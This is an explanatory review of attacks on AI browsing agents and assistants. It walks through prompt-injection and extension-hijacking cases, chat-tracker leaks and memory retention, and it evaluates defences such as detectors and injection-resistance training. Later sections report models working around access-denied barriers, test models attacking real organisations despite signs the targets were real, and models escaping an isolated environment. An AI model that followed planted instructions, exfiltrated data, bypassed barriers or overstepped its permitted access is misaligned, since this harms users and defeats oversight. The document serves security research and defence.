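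*Trust No AI* (2024) describes a prompt injection that leaked data from Copilot. A phishing email got the assistant to search the user's inbox and put what it found into a link, in characters the user couldn't see. The user had to click the link for the data to leak. Microsoft fixed the flaw in July 2024. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of a prompt injection that extracted data from an AI system in commercial use, but the Copilot leak came earlier. EchoLeak's main advance was that it didn't need a click.

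A similar attack, ShadowLeak, worked on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when the user had connected it to Gmail. The attacker sent the user an email with hidden instructions for the agent to find sensitive messages and open a web address containing them. OpenAI's servers made the request, so the user's browser and the employer's monitoring software might have no record of it. The researchers reported that the attack worked every time in controlled tests.

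### Brave's attacks on Comet

The browser maker Brave was developing its own browsing agent in 2025 when it examined Perplexity's Comet for comparison. *Agentic Browser Security*, by Chaikin and Sahib, describes an attack that starts with a Reddit comment hidden behind a spoiler tag, which covers text until a reader clicks on it. The user only had to open the post and press Comet's button for summarising a page.

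Comet's agent then went to the user's Perplexity account page and read their email address. It used the address to start a new login, so Perplexity emailed a one-time code. The agent read the code in Gmail, where the user was already logged in, and posted both the address and the code as a reply to the Reddit comment. Anyone who saw the reply in time could take over the Perplexity account. The attacker needed only an ordinary Reddit account.

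Perplexity changed Comet two days after Brave reported the problem, but Brave found the next day that the fix was incomplete. A test on 13 August suggested that a later fix had worked, but it covered only the attacks Brave tried that day. Brave published its findings a week later, then discovered that Comet was still vulnerable to this kind of attack and reported it again.

In October 2025, Chaikin and Sahib described another attack on Comet in Brave's post *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*. Comet let users take a screenshot of a page and ask about it. Brave wrote instructions on a page in pale blue on a yellow background, which people would struggle to see, and Comet followed them when they appeared in the screenshot. Another browser, Fellou, resisted some hidden instructions but followed visible ones when the user only asked it to open the page. Willison (2025) noted that the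 post doesn't make clear whether either company had fixed its flaw.

Findings from outside researchers matter more for Comet because little other evidence is public. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of released agents, placed Comet at the highest of its autonomy levels and found no published safety evaluation results and no documented third-party testing for it.

### BioShocking

In June 2026, LayerX published an attack that worked on six products: Atlas, Comet, Fellou, Genspark, Sigma and Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome. The attack is named after the video game *BioShock*, whose main character is brainwashed into believing a false reality.

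The attacker controlled a web page containing a puzzle, which the user asked the agent to solve. The puzzle rewarded wrong answers, such as 2 + 2 = 5. Its last step required the agent to open another page and copy the contents of a text box. That page redirected the browser to a GitHub code repository belonging to the user's employer, where the user was logged in. All six agents copied server login details from a harmless test file in the repository and submitted them to finish the puzzle. None of them warned the user.

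LayerX says an agent stops applying its safety rules once it believes it is in a fictional world, which would make the attack a jailbreak combined with a prompt injection. A simpler explanation may be that the user had asked the agent to win, copying the text was the next move, and the redirect made it less obvious where the text came from. LayerX would have needed to repeat the test with a normal puzzle that rewarded right answers to distinguish between these explanations. Its report describes no such comparison and gives no success rates, so it shows that all six products could fail in this way but leaves the cause uncertain.

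According to LayerX, OpenAI fixed the problem in Atlas, Perplexity closed the report without acting, and the makers of Fellou, Genspark and Sigma never replied. Anthropic tried to fix its extension, but LayerX says the patch failed. Mascellino (2026) repeats this account in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* and adds that his publication had asked the companies for comment. LayerX contacted Anthropic in January 2026 and the other companies in October 2025, so all of them had at least five months' notice before publication.

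### BragJack

An attacker with an extension in the victim's browser can take control of an assistant without fooling its model. The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026) describes how Gal Weizman of Forever Security did this in those four browsers and in the Claude extension. The attack, BragJack, exploits the way these assistants are split between the browser and a particular web page run by the assistant's maker, such as gemini.google.com for Chrome. The part inside the browser can take actions such as capturing screenshots or clicking on pages, and it accepts commands only from that web page.

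Browsers don't let ordinary extensions send commands to that part directly, but they do let extensions change web pages. Weizman's extension inserted its own code into the trusted page using two common permissions, one for changing pages, which ad blockers also need, and one for changing network traffic. The assistant then treated commands from that code as if they came from the assistant's developer.

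The damage depended on what each assistant could do:

| Product | What the extension could reach |
|---|---|
| Chrome | Local files, screenshots, camera and microphone, but not control of the agent |
| Comet | Local files, screenshots, browsing history and control of the agent |
| Edge, Opera Neon and the Claude extension | Control of the agent |

*Security Check-in Quick Hits* (Trent, 2026) reports a demonstration in which the extension made an agent summarise the user's emails and send them out. Training a model to ignore instructions in web pages would do little to prevent this, because the extension's instructions arrive through the channel reserved for the product's maker.

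Google had fixed the Chrome flaw in January 2026, before Weizman extended the method to the other four products. Microsoft fixed Edge in July. Both flaws are listed in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, with severity scores of 8.8 for Chrome and 4.2 for Edge. The findings on Comet, Opera Neon and the Claude extension are not listed and rest on Forever Security's own account, although it says that all the companies paid it rewards. The smallest reported reward was $600, from Anthropic, and the largest were $7,000 each, from Google and Perplexity.

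Anthropic's extension had already drawn criticism that summer. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Claude’s AI assistant could be manipulated through browser extensions* that Manifold Security had alerted Anthropic several times and warned that a few lines of code could still push Claude into tasks involving Gmail and calendars.

### Seven browsers compared

Case reports are hard to compare because each researcher chooses different products and attacks. In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) of the University of Washington investigated the same questions for each of seven products. They ran their tests in late January and early February 2026, using web pages they had built.

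A frame displays one web page inside another, and a news site can use one to show an advert. If the frame and the outer page come from different origins, the same-origin policy stops either from reading the other. In four of the seven products, the agent could read both.

| Product | Reads frames from other sites | Types into pages for the user | Reads passwords shown as dots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas, agent mode | Yes | Yes | Yes, if logged in |
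| Claude extension | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | Yes | No |
| Comet | Yes | Yes, except passwords | No |
| Edge with Copilot | No | No | No |
| Brave Leo | No | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No |

When one web page is embedded in another, an agent that can read both and type into one can carry data into it from the other. Suppose an email site displays a malicious advert in a frame. The user asks for a summary, and text in the advert tells the agent to include the whole page and enter the result in a form inside the advert. The form then submits itself. Roesner and Kohlbrenner made this kind of attack work on Atlas, both from the frame and from the outer page. The attack from the frame is more realistic, because websites with private data often refuse to load inside someone else's page.

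Gemini, Claude and Comet had the access that the attack requires, but Roesner and Kohlbrenner found no planted instruction that worked on them. They hadn't tried to write sophisticated ones. In their basic test, they told each agent to follow the page's instructions, which made the attacker's job easier than in Brave's test, where the user asked only for a summary. Atlas complied and the other three refused. OpenAI declined the researchers' report because it didn't include a complete prompt injection attack. That is a fair objection to using the study to judge how easily Atlas's model could be fooled, but the researchers were investigating what an agent could reach after an injection had succeeded.

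The researchers also found that an agent could mix up information from different sites without any injection. Their test pages listed animals that a fictional Alice liked. Near the end of the experiments, Comet combined seven animals from earlier pages and conversations into one answer. The researchers suggest, but didn't test, that a fake bank page could leave a false phone number in an agent's history in the same way, and that the agent might later give it to the user as the bank's real number.

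Microsoft partly funded the study through gifts, and Edge was among the more restricted products. The researchers published their prompts and test pages, so others can check the result. It may already be out of date, because Gemini gained the ability to type into pages during the study, and by September BragJack could control an agent in Edge, although Edge had taken no actions in the earlier tests. Firefox, the most restricted product, passed the model only the main page's text, and only after the user clicked a button, but it also did the least for the user.

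### Ways in and out that recur

In EchoLeak and ShadowLeak, the attacker sent an email. In the first Comet attack, the attacker posted a comment on someone else's site, while BioShocking used the attacker's own page. BragJack required the most access because the malicious extension had to be installed in the browser already.

Two of the leaks passed through trusted services. EchoLeak used a Microsoft server, and Comet's agent posted the stolen code on Reddit, the site its user was reading. A rule allowing only trusted sites would have let both through. OpenAI's check that a web address was already public wouldn't have stopped the Reddit leak either, because the data was in a comment, not the address.

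Some of the access also had nothing to do with the user's task. Summarising a Reddit post didn't require Comet to have access to Gmail, and playing a puzzle doesn't require an agent to have access to an employer's code repository. Separating these tasks from the user's logged-in accounts would have prevented both leaks with little loss of usefulness. Restricting access is a harder choice in the case of EchoLeak, because Copilot's main purpose is to search company mail and files, and employees often want that search to include outside email.

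### One path or the whole class

Companies often blocked the specific method that researchers had shown them. After EchoLeak, Microsoft began removing the unusual links and embedded images from incoming outside content. This blocks a known method, but attackers can look for others. Microsoft also reportedly added options to exclude outside messages from some of Copilot's work. These options protect against many more attacks, including undiscovered ones, but Copilot may then miss useful information.

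In August 2026, more than a year after the EchoLeak fix, researchers got Copilot to leak a password, according to SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026). The same article describes an attack on xAI's chatbot Grok that used a web page containing encrypted instructions and the key to decrypt them. The encrypted text was meaningless to a filter, but Grok decrypted it and followed the instructions. Grok was still leaking data when the article appeared, although xAI had known about the flaw since June.

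Smaller companies' assistants are vulnerable too. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes a zero-click leak of project tickets and internal documents from Atlassian's workplace assistant. The attack worked despite the settings that organisations use to control the assistant's web searches.

Several researchers want browsers to apply the same-origin policy to agents, which would address all attacks that carry data between sites. Trail of Bits demonstrated data theft on several browsers and made this policy its main recommendation in *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026). It didn't name the browsers because their makers declined to coordinate on disclosure. Wang and colleagues, who had measured how often Atlas and Comet copied data between sites, built such a policy into BrowserOS. In Chrome, Google limits which sites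 an agent may use for a task and has a second model check the agent's actions. Roesner and Kohlbrenner point out that it is unclear how Chrome decides which sites are relevant, or whether a malicious page could influence the decision.

A policy of this kind wouldn't stop every attack in these reports. In EchoLeak, the email and the confidential files were both inside Microsoft's service, so the model could combine them without visiting a second website. Preventing BragJack instead requires keeping extensions out of the page that sends the assistant its instructions. Google's fix didn't protect the other four products.

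### Who finds the flaws

Most of the researchers have a commercial interest in the results. LayerX sells browser security software, and Brave makes a browser that competes with Comet. Unit 42 used its report on the Chrome flaw to recommend its parent company's browser. This interest may affect which products researchers examine and how they describe the danger, but it doesn't make a demonstration false.

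A reported flaw is more credible when someone other than its finder has confirmed it. EchoLeak and the Chrome and Edge parts of BragJack are the best supported, because the affected companies acknowledged and fixed them. Perplexity's repeated fixes support Brave's first finding. Much of BioShocking is supported only by LayerX's own account.

Even a well-confirmed case doesn't show how often an attack would succeed, and nobody chose these products to be representative. Comet appears in Brave's reports, BioShocking, BragJack and the Washington study. It may be unusually vulnerable, or a well-known browser with a powerful agent may simply attract more researchers.

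### Demonstrations and crimes

All of these attacks were demonstrations. News coverage from October to early December 2026 appears to contain no confirmed case of a criminal hijacking a browsing assistant to steal from a real victim, though such a theft may have gone unreported.

Criminals are trying to attack AI assistants and agents with hidden instructions, though the two examples below don't show that any attempt caused losses. The security company Barracuda found phishing emails with hidden instructions for AI assistants (Mascellino, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, 2026). In July, Zscaler, another security company, found websites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency (Mascellino, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, 2026).

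Coding agents face related attacks, such as one on the coding tool Cline (Willison, 2026). Cline's developers had Claude sort new bug reports automatically and allowed it to run commands. An instruction in a bug report's title could start a chain of steps that changed the software Cline released to its users.

Criminals have also stolen people's conversations with assistants on a large scale by a simpler method, using browser extensions that read the chats without having to make the assistant do anything. CyberInsider describes two malicious Chrome extensions with 900,000 users that copied AI chats and sent the addresses of visited pages to the attackers every half hour. It also mentions free VPN extensions, with more than 8 million downloads, that had been capturing chats since July 2025. G DATA (2026) examined one of these, Urban VPN, which had a rating of 4.7 stars, and found that it intercepted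 conversations with eight AI services even when the VPN was switched off.

They also make BragJack more plausible, because they show that attackers can get a malicious extension into a large number of browsers. Agentic browsers may sometimes make this easier. Microsoft investigated extensions that imitated popular AI tools and found that some agentic browsers had downloaded them without the user's explicit approval.

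The lack of confirmed thefts by hijacked assistants is some evidence that such thefts are still rare, but victims might not notice one. EchoLeak would have left at most a broken image in an otherwise normal answer, and ShadowLeak might have left no trace on any system the victim's employer could inspect.

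## Disclosure and harm without an attacker

An assistant can expose private data even when nobody is trying to steal it. To answer a question, it often has to pass parts of that question to other companies, and some of them keep what they receive. It can also misjudge what its user wants and share a file or buy something without approval.

### Where one question goes

Suppose a user started taking an antidepressant last week and now feels dizzy. They ask an assistant whether the drug could be the cause, and tell it to book a clinic appointment on a free afternoon. The assistant can search the web, open pages and use the user's calendar. Parts of the request could end up in all of these places:

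| Place | What it may receive |
|---|---|
| The assistant's provider | The whole question, the pages the assistant reads and the calendar entries it retrieves |
| The model's developer, if that is another company | The same text, because the model needs it to answer |
| The search provider | A query that names the drug and the symptom |
| Websites | The addresses the agent opens, its clicks, and whatever it types into the booking form |
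| The calendar service | A new entry with the clinic's name |
| Stored memory | A note that the user takes an antidepressant |
| Logs | Copies of questions and tool calls, at the provider, a tool's maker or the user's employer |
| Advertising and analytics companies | The conversation's title or address, and sometimes the question itself |

Even a fragment of a confidential business question can reveal the secret. If a company asks an assistant to research a rival it may buy, the search provider could guess the plan from the queries alone.

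Four terms for how a company handles data are easy to confuse. Retention is how long the company keeps the data. Training means using conversations to improve later models. Human review means that employees or contractors read some conversations, for instance to investigate misuse. Disclosure means passing data to another company. A user who opts out of training may still have their conversations stored for years, and a company that deletes chats after a month may already have sent parts of them to an analytics firm.

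*Tracking Conversations* (Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026) describes three kinds of privacy setting in chatbots. Users can turn off memory or delete saved entries, opt out of training, or open a private chat, which typically keeps that conversation out of both memory and training. The notices that accompany private chats mostly cover retention, training and personalisation. Private chats also limit tracking by other companies, although the notices don't present them as a way to do so.

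### Trackers on chat pages

Many websites include advertising and analytics companies' scripts, which report what visitors do. These scripts usually send the companies the page's title and address. On a shopping site, the title might be the name of a shoe. A chat service generates the title from the user's question, so the same script would send something like "Dizziness on new antidepressant".

Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2026), in *Penny for Your Prompts*, looked for such leaks in 42 chat services in May 2026. They created accounts, asked questions, moved between conversations and recorded everything the browser sent. Twenty-one services sent conversation titles to trackers, and nine sent the user's exact words. Among the 25 general-purpose services, 13 sent titles or questions, and eight of those also gave the user's email address to a company that received the conversation data.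 That company could then connect the conversation to a named person.

Services for health, law and education were no safer. Eight of the 17 sent titles and five sent exact questions, including one about anxiety and trouble sleeping. A legal assistant called AI Lawyer sent the title and the user's email address to Meta and ByteDance in the same request.

The researchers think the tracking tools collect this material inadvertently, because their designers had ordinary websites in mind. Companies can fix the problem quickly once they know about it. The companies behind ChatGPT and Grok removed the trackers responsible during the study, and the company behind TheLawGPT changed a tracker's settings after the researchers reported the leak.

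In an earlier, smaller audit, published in April, Jazlan and colleagues asked 20 chatbots a single question, "pregnancy test near me". Seventeen chatbots sent some information to at least one outside company. Fifteen sent the conversation's web address or an identifier, which doesn't reveal the text but lets the recipient connect later activity to the same chat. Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn sent readable parts of both the question and the answer to Microsoft Clarity, which records visits to a site so its owner can replay them. Genspark also sent the whole question to Google Maps, although coordinates would have been enough to display the map.

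Seven of the 20 chatbots offered a private mode, and in those sessions the researchers saw no content or identity reach an outside company. But a test with one question can miss leaks. Bekos and colleagues examined nine services action by action and found that six leaked as soon as the user submitted a question, and all nine leaked when the user returned to an earlier conversation.

The results also differ between studies. Jazlan and colleagues found that Claude sent a page title containing a word from the user's question to Intercom, which runs its customer-support window. Claude isn't among the leaking services in the May audit, so either Claude had changed or the two methods captured different traffic. Both teams used browsers that didn't block trackers, and Bekos and colleagues accepted every consent request, so more cautious users would probably expose less.

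The privacy policies wouldn't have told users much. All 20 chatbots in the April audit had a policy that mentioned purposes such as analytics or support, but eight policies named none of the outside companies the researchers observed. The policies of Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn named some recipients but left out Clarity, which was receiving the conversations.

### Assistants that read every page

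A browser assistant can also collect information that its user never typed into the chat. In *Big Help or Big Brother?*, Vekaria, Canino and colleagues (2025) audited ten popular Chrome extensions that answer questions about web pages (the published version covers nine). They routed the browser's traffic through a proxy, a program that decrypted and recorded each request. With each extension, they visited ten public and ten private sites, including a health portal, a mailbox and a tax site. On each page, they asked for a summary and then asked a follow-up question.

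The extensions often sent the full page to their makers' servers. Several used information from the health portal to answer questions about medical history. Harpa sent health records, student records and private messages, although its makers stated in the Chrome store that it didn't collect user data. Only Merlin sent what the user had typed into forms, including a social security number on the tax site. It also passed the user's questions to Google Analytics.

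The problem in these tests was that most extensions handled a medical record the same way as a news article, and that Merlin sent a number no summary could need. Some data had to be sent, because the user had asked for a summary and an extension that relies on a remote model must send it something. All ten extensions also appeared not to act on ordinary browsing until the user interacted with them, though some started automatically after a web search.

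Two extensions used other designs. Wiseone asked for permission on each new site. Perplexity's extension sent only the page's address, and the company's server fetched the page without the user's login, so the server never received the private version. An assistant designed this way can't help with private pages. Perplexity's later browser, Comet, does work inside the user's logged-in sessions, as Brave's attack on it showed.

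Vekaria and colleagues say that collecting the health records clearly violates HIPAA, the US health privacy law. That is debatable, because HIPAA mainly binds healthcare providers, insurers and their contractors, and may not cover a patient who installs an extension. Merlin's privacy policy for the EU and UK said that it collects personal data from users' prompts, according to Euronews (2025).

The researchers also tested whether the extensions built profiles of their users. They posed as a rich man from southern California, born in the 1980s, who liked horses. After revealing these facts, they asked yes-or-no questions about each one and requested holiday suggestions, first in the same tab and then in a new one. When the facts came up in searches, four extensions (Monica, Sider, ChatGPT for Google and Copilot: AI Assistant) recalled all five and used them in their suggestions. Perplexity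 and TinaMind showed no strong signs of profiling.

However, Monica and Sider also answered "yes" to some of the questions in a control test, before the researchers had revealed anything. Some of their later "yes" answers may therefore have been guesses, or based on an assumption that someone who asks about horses likes them. The study shows that some extensions remembered what users told them, but the evidence that they built profiles was weaker when the researchers only browsed relevant pages without stating the facts.

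### What agents reveal to the sites they visit

An agent that shops or fills in forms can tell a website more than the task requires. In *SPILLage*, Roh, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) gave agents 180 shopping tasks for Amazon and eBay. Each request mixed useful facts with irrelevant ones. For example, a user looking for glucose test strips might also mention a recent divorce. The agent could reveal the divorce by typing it into the search box or by clicking on products for newly divorced people.

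Across 1,080 runs, agents disclosed irrelevant facts through clicks, scrolling and other navigation about five times as often as through typed text. A filter that checks only what an agent types would therefore miss most of these disclosures. Instructions to avoid oversharing didn't solve the problem and sometimes made it worse. Removing the irrelevant facts before the agent started worked better and increased the share of tasks it completed by up to 17.9%.

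The counts may overstate what the shops could learn. A language model judged each action with access to the user's request, a list of the irrelevant facts and the agent's next goal. A shop sees only the action, which many other customers may take for unrelated reasons. The agents ran on GPT-4o, o3 and o4-mini, which are now old.

### What memory keeps

Stored memory can carry a detail from one task into another months later. Most chatbots with memory turn it on by default. Jarin, Le and Markopoulou tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and the companion chatbot Replika in *FORGETMENOT* (November 2026). They invented two people with personal details unusual enough that an assistant was unlikely to guess them. They mentioned the details in conversation and later questioned the assistants about them.

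On average, the memory that users could view held about 20% less personal information than the assistants had stored, so a detail missing from it, such as a user's antidepressant, might still be stored. Deleting everything removed most of the information, but all five assistants still revealed some details afterwards, including some about health and self-harm. The companies don't publish how their memory systems work, so the researchers had to infer what was stored from the assistants' behaviour.

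Pasted text can add to an assistant's memory by accident, because an email or a set of notes may contain a phrase such as "remember this" that was meant for a human reader. When the researchers pasted in such text before asking for an unrelated task, the amount of personal information stored rose by 25% in Copilot, 15% in Claude and 10% in Gemini. They also got Gemini to put stored details into emails to other people, but that test seems to have used text written for that purpose, which makes it closer to prompt injection.

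### OpenAI's workplace tests

An agent with access to company systems can disclose data by making an ordinary office mistake. OpenAI tested for this before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, using realistic email, messaging, browsing, project-management and sales software. Every task had a safe solution, but OpenAI made the tests deliberately hard, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions, so the results don't show how often agents make such mistakes in normal work. OpenAI calls the category "data exfiltration", which seems to cover any improper disclosure in these tests, since its description of them mentions no attacker.

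OpenAI ran the tests with and without a confirmation policy, a set of instructions for the model to get the user's approval before actions such as making a purchase or sending certain messages. Users get the policy by default.

| Model | Exfiltration, no policy | Exfiltration, with policy | Unauthorised transactions, no policy | Unauthorised transactions, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 15.4% | 8.5% | 33.5% | 5.3% |
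| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.6% | 4.6% | 24.6% | 4.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 14.1% | 8.8% | 38.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4.3% | 4.5% | 6.8% | 4.3% |

OpenAI doesn't explain why the policy reduced Sol's exfiltration rate but not Astra's. One likely reason is that Astra had less room to improve. OpenAI had trained it to be careful with consequential actions and to follow this kind of policy. Astra's rate without the policy was already about half of Sol's rate with the policy.

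The older models' results suggest another reason. The policy cut unauthorised transactions by at least 80% in all three, but exfiltration by only 38 to 52%. A purchase has an obvious point at which to ask for approval, whereas a disclosure may happen during a routine step, such as attaching the wrong one of two similar files. OpenAI's launch announcement for Astra gives the example of sharing a dashboard too broadly. A model that doesn't detect a disclosure is unlikely to ask for approval, so if most of Astra's remaining mistakes are of this kind, the policy wouldn't prevent them.

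The rise from 4.3% to 4.5% is not evidence that the policy made Astra worse. OpenAI doesn't give the number of cases, but if they were independent, each setup would need about 80,000 cases before a difference this small could be distinguished from chance.

Agents can also do harm by working around an obstacle. In another of OpenAI's tests, each model met a barrier, such as an access-denied error, partway through an office task. At their highest reasoning settings, Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Most of these situations were low-stakes, and OpenAI had switched off safeguards that might have stopped the models.

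### Test models that entered real systems

The stakes were much higher when models in security tests had internet access by mistake. Anthropic disclosed three such incidents on 30 July 2026 in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. Anthropic had asked Claude models to break into invented companies in a simulation and told them they had no internet access. They did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that built the tests.

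The models entered the systems of three real organisations. In one incident, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, harmful software that a model had published online ran on 15 outside systems. Anthropic found the incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs, and the two organisations it contacted first hadn't noticed anything. It later found a fourth incident, but a search of about 481 million records turned up no others as serious.

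At first, Anthropic considered these mainly operational failures, because the models had reason to think that everything was simulated. In September, it revised its view, concluding that the models had explained away strong evidence that the systems were real and had been willing to cause harm to complete their task. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that attacking it was part of the exercise. Researchers also reran parts of Claude Mythos 5's incident with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

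Newer models did better but were still unreliable. In a simulated version of the task, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use because these tasks told the models to attack something and the usual safeguards were off.

Even so, the incidents show that telling a model what it can reach does not limit its access. The false statement about internet access may have made matters worse by giving the models a reason to treat real systems as simulated. A company would make the same mistake if it told an assistant it was using a test copy of a customer database but connected it to the real one. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the test machines had been cut off from the internet as planned.

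But isolation can also fail. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Some tasks also need internet access, so they can't be fully isolated. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a case in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately connected Mythos 5 to the internet for a security test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions there.

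## How well defences work when tested

Developers can train the model to ignore planted instructions, screen pages before the model reads them, check actions before software carries them out, or keep untrusted text away from the part of the system that decides what to do. A defence can look strong in testing because the attacks were weak, or because it blocks harmless work along with the attacks. A good test therefore compares the same assistant with and without the defence, lets the attacker revise the attacks, and counts how many ordinary tasks the assistant still completes.

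### Twelve defences and an adaptive attacker

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences, ten aimed mainly at prompt injection and two at jailbreaks. Most had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, the rate rose above 90% for most of them. The researchers included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which all sell models that need such defences.

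The study's main automatic attacker, like BrowseSafe-Adapt, used language models to write, score and revise planted text. It had up to 800 attempts per scenario, and if the defence was a detector, it also received the detector's score.

The table shows results for Gemini 2.5 Pro on AgentDojo, which simulates office, chat, travel and banking tasks. The attack columns show the share of scenarios in which the attacker succeeded. Spotlighting marks untrusted text so that the model can distinguish it from trusted text, and sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. If the same tool call appears in both runs, it probably came from the untrusted text.

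| Defence | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| PromptGuard (detector) | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| Model Armor (detector) | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| Protect AI (detector) | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 58% |
| PIGuard (detector) | 0% | 71% | 39% |

In this test, spotlighting and sandwiching did almost nothing to stop attacks, though they barely reduced the number of harmless tasks the agent completed. PIGuard resisted attacks best, but the agent completed only about half as many harmless tasks with it.

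The defences did better with GPT-5 Mini, where spotlighting cut the success rate of adaptive attacks from 75% to 47%. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger attack budget would close that gap, but they didn't test this. They also ran a contest with more than 500 participants. In the 29 scenarios that both people and the automatic attacker tried, at least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the automatic attacker succeeded in 69% of them.

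These attackers had far more feedback and patience than most people who plant text on websites. The study shows that the defences don't stop a determined attacker, though several had seemed to. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks, and most injections researchers have found on the live web are unsophisticated.

### Training the model to ignore planted instructions

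Anthropic uses reinforcement learning to train its models to resist instructions planted in web content. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task many times, and a reward strengthens the behaviour the developer wants. Here, the model works through simulated web content and receives the reward when it identifies the planted instructions and refuses to comply. This method is attractive because the protection is part of the model, so every product that uses the model has it.

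The clearest comparison of a model before and after such training involves Meta SecAlign, an open version of Llama 3.3 70B trained on examples of injections. In Nasr and colleagues' tests, a fixed attack succeeded in 35% of scenarios against the original model and 5% against the trained one. An adaptive attack succeeded in 100% of scenarios against the original and 96% against the trained model. The training therefore seldom prevented the adaptive attack, but it raised the median number of attempts a successful attack needed from 14 to 37. It caused no visible loss of usefulness, since the trained model completed more harmless tasks than the original.

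Many of the attacks on models trained in this way were disguised as messages from the system, which the training examples apparently hadn't covered well enough. Nasr and colleagues draw a lesson from research on image recognition, where training on a fixed set of attacks generalised badly. Training gave real protection only when developers kept generating new attacks against the model throughout the process, and then only against the kinds of attack they had generated.

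Large developers now use automated attackers in training, and some of their models resist adaptive attacks much better than others. In BrowseSafe-Adapt, the attacker succeeded on about 31% of tasks against Claude Sonnet 5 and 95% against Kimi K2. The two models differ in many ways besides this training, so the gap doesn't measure the training's effect. In Anthropic's September retest, an improved attacker succeeded in nine out of ten attempts on a model that had resisted the attacker's earlier version, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on this training.

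### Detectors that screen pages

A detector is a separate classifier that reads a page before the agent does. If the detector flags the page, the software can block it, remove the suspicious part or attach a warning.

Detectors easily learn to rely on features unrelated to the attack. For example, if the attacked pages in the training data are mostly forum posts and the harmless ones are mostly news articles, a detector can score well by recognising forums. Chen and colleagues avoided this by pairing every attacked page in BrowseSafe++ with a copy that lacks the injection. They used the pairs to train BrowseSafe-Guard, which consists of two small models, one for text and one for screenshots. The text model reads a page in short overlapping stretches, and the most suspicious stretch determines the page's score.

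The researchers compared the detector with general-purpose models instructed to look for injections. They measured accuracy by F1, which combines the share of attacked pages that a detector flags with the share of its flags that are correct. A perfect detector scores 100. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless pages that a detector flags.

| Detector | HTML: F1 | HTML: false positives | Markdown: F1 | Markdown: false positives | Accessibility tree: F1 | Accessibility tree: false positives |
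|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98.29 | 1.35% | 93.26 | 7.40% | 92.98 | 5.77% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.55 | 14.32% | 91.30 | 15.10% | 91.55 | 13.82% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.22 | 25.32% | 89.54 | 20.98% | 87.44 | 27.64% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.50 | 4.03% | 84.89 | 3.77% | 84.44 | 4.84% |

BrowseSafe-Guard also costs less to run, at about $0.18 per 1,000 pages compared with $19 to $181 for the large commercial models. On screenshots, it scored an F1 of 93.32 with 6.08% false positives, while the best general-purpose model scored 78.70 with 28.08%.

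The comparison favours the small detector, BrowseSafe-Guard, because it was trained on 29,500 pairs from the same benchmark, while the general-purpose models were given only a written policy. Attacks written in a new style would presumably lower BrowseSafe-Guard's score more than the other models' scores.

Chen and colleagues put the BrowseSafe-Guard detector in front of an agent that used Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The detector blocked 94.53% of the pages with the original injections. When the attacker could revise the injections, the detector reduced the share of tasks with a successful attack from 78.91% to 60.35% after eight attempts, but only from 93.55% to 84.18% after 64. Nearly all the successful attacks had got past the detector. It also blocked some harmless pages, so the agent completed 91.21% of tasks on harmless pages instead of 97.85%.

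While working on a task, a model may also follow an attack that it can recognise in a separate test. Across 15 models, Chen and colleagues found 11,035 cases in which a model took some step towards carrying out a planted instruction. In 74.15% of them, the same model had flagged the same page when tested separately. Having the model inspect each page first might prevent many of these failures, but it would also cause false alarms.

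### When attacks are rare

Half of the pages in Chen and colleagues' test contained an injection. The share on the live web is tiny, so a larger proportion of alarms there would be false.

Suppose, for illustration, that an assistant opens a million pages and 100 of them contain an injection. A detector that catches 95% of injections and falsely flags 1.35% of harmless pages would produce 95 correct alarms and about 13,500 false ones, so only one alarm in 143 would be real.

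In general, let $\pi$ be the share of pages with an injection, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-positive rate. The share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d+(1-\pi)f}.$$

With these numbers, only about 0.7% of alarms would be real, and the F1 score, which was above 98 in the test, would be about 1.4. The scores would fall because the detector would check far more harmless pages, not because it had become worse. GPT-6 Astra's false-positive rate on HTML would produce about 143,000 false alarms. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.0095%, or roughly one harmless page in 10,500.

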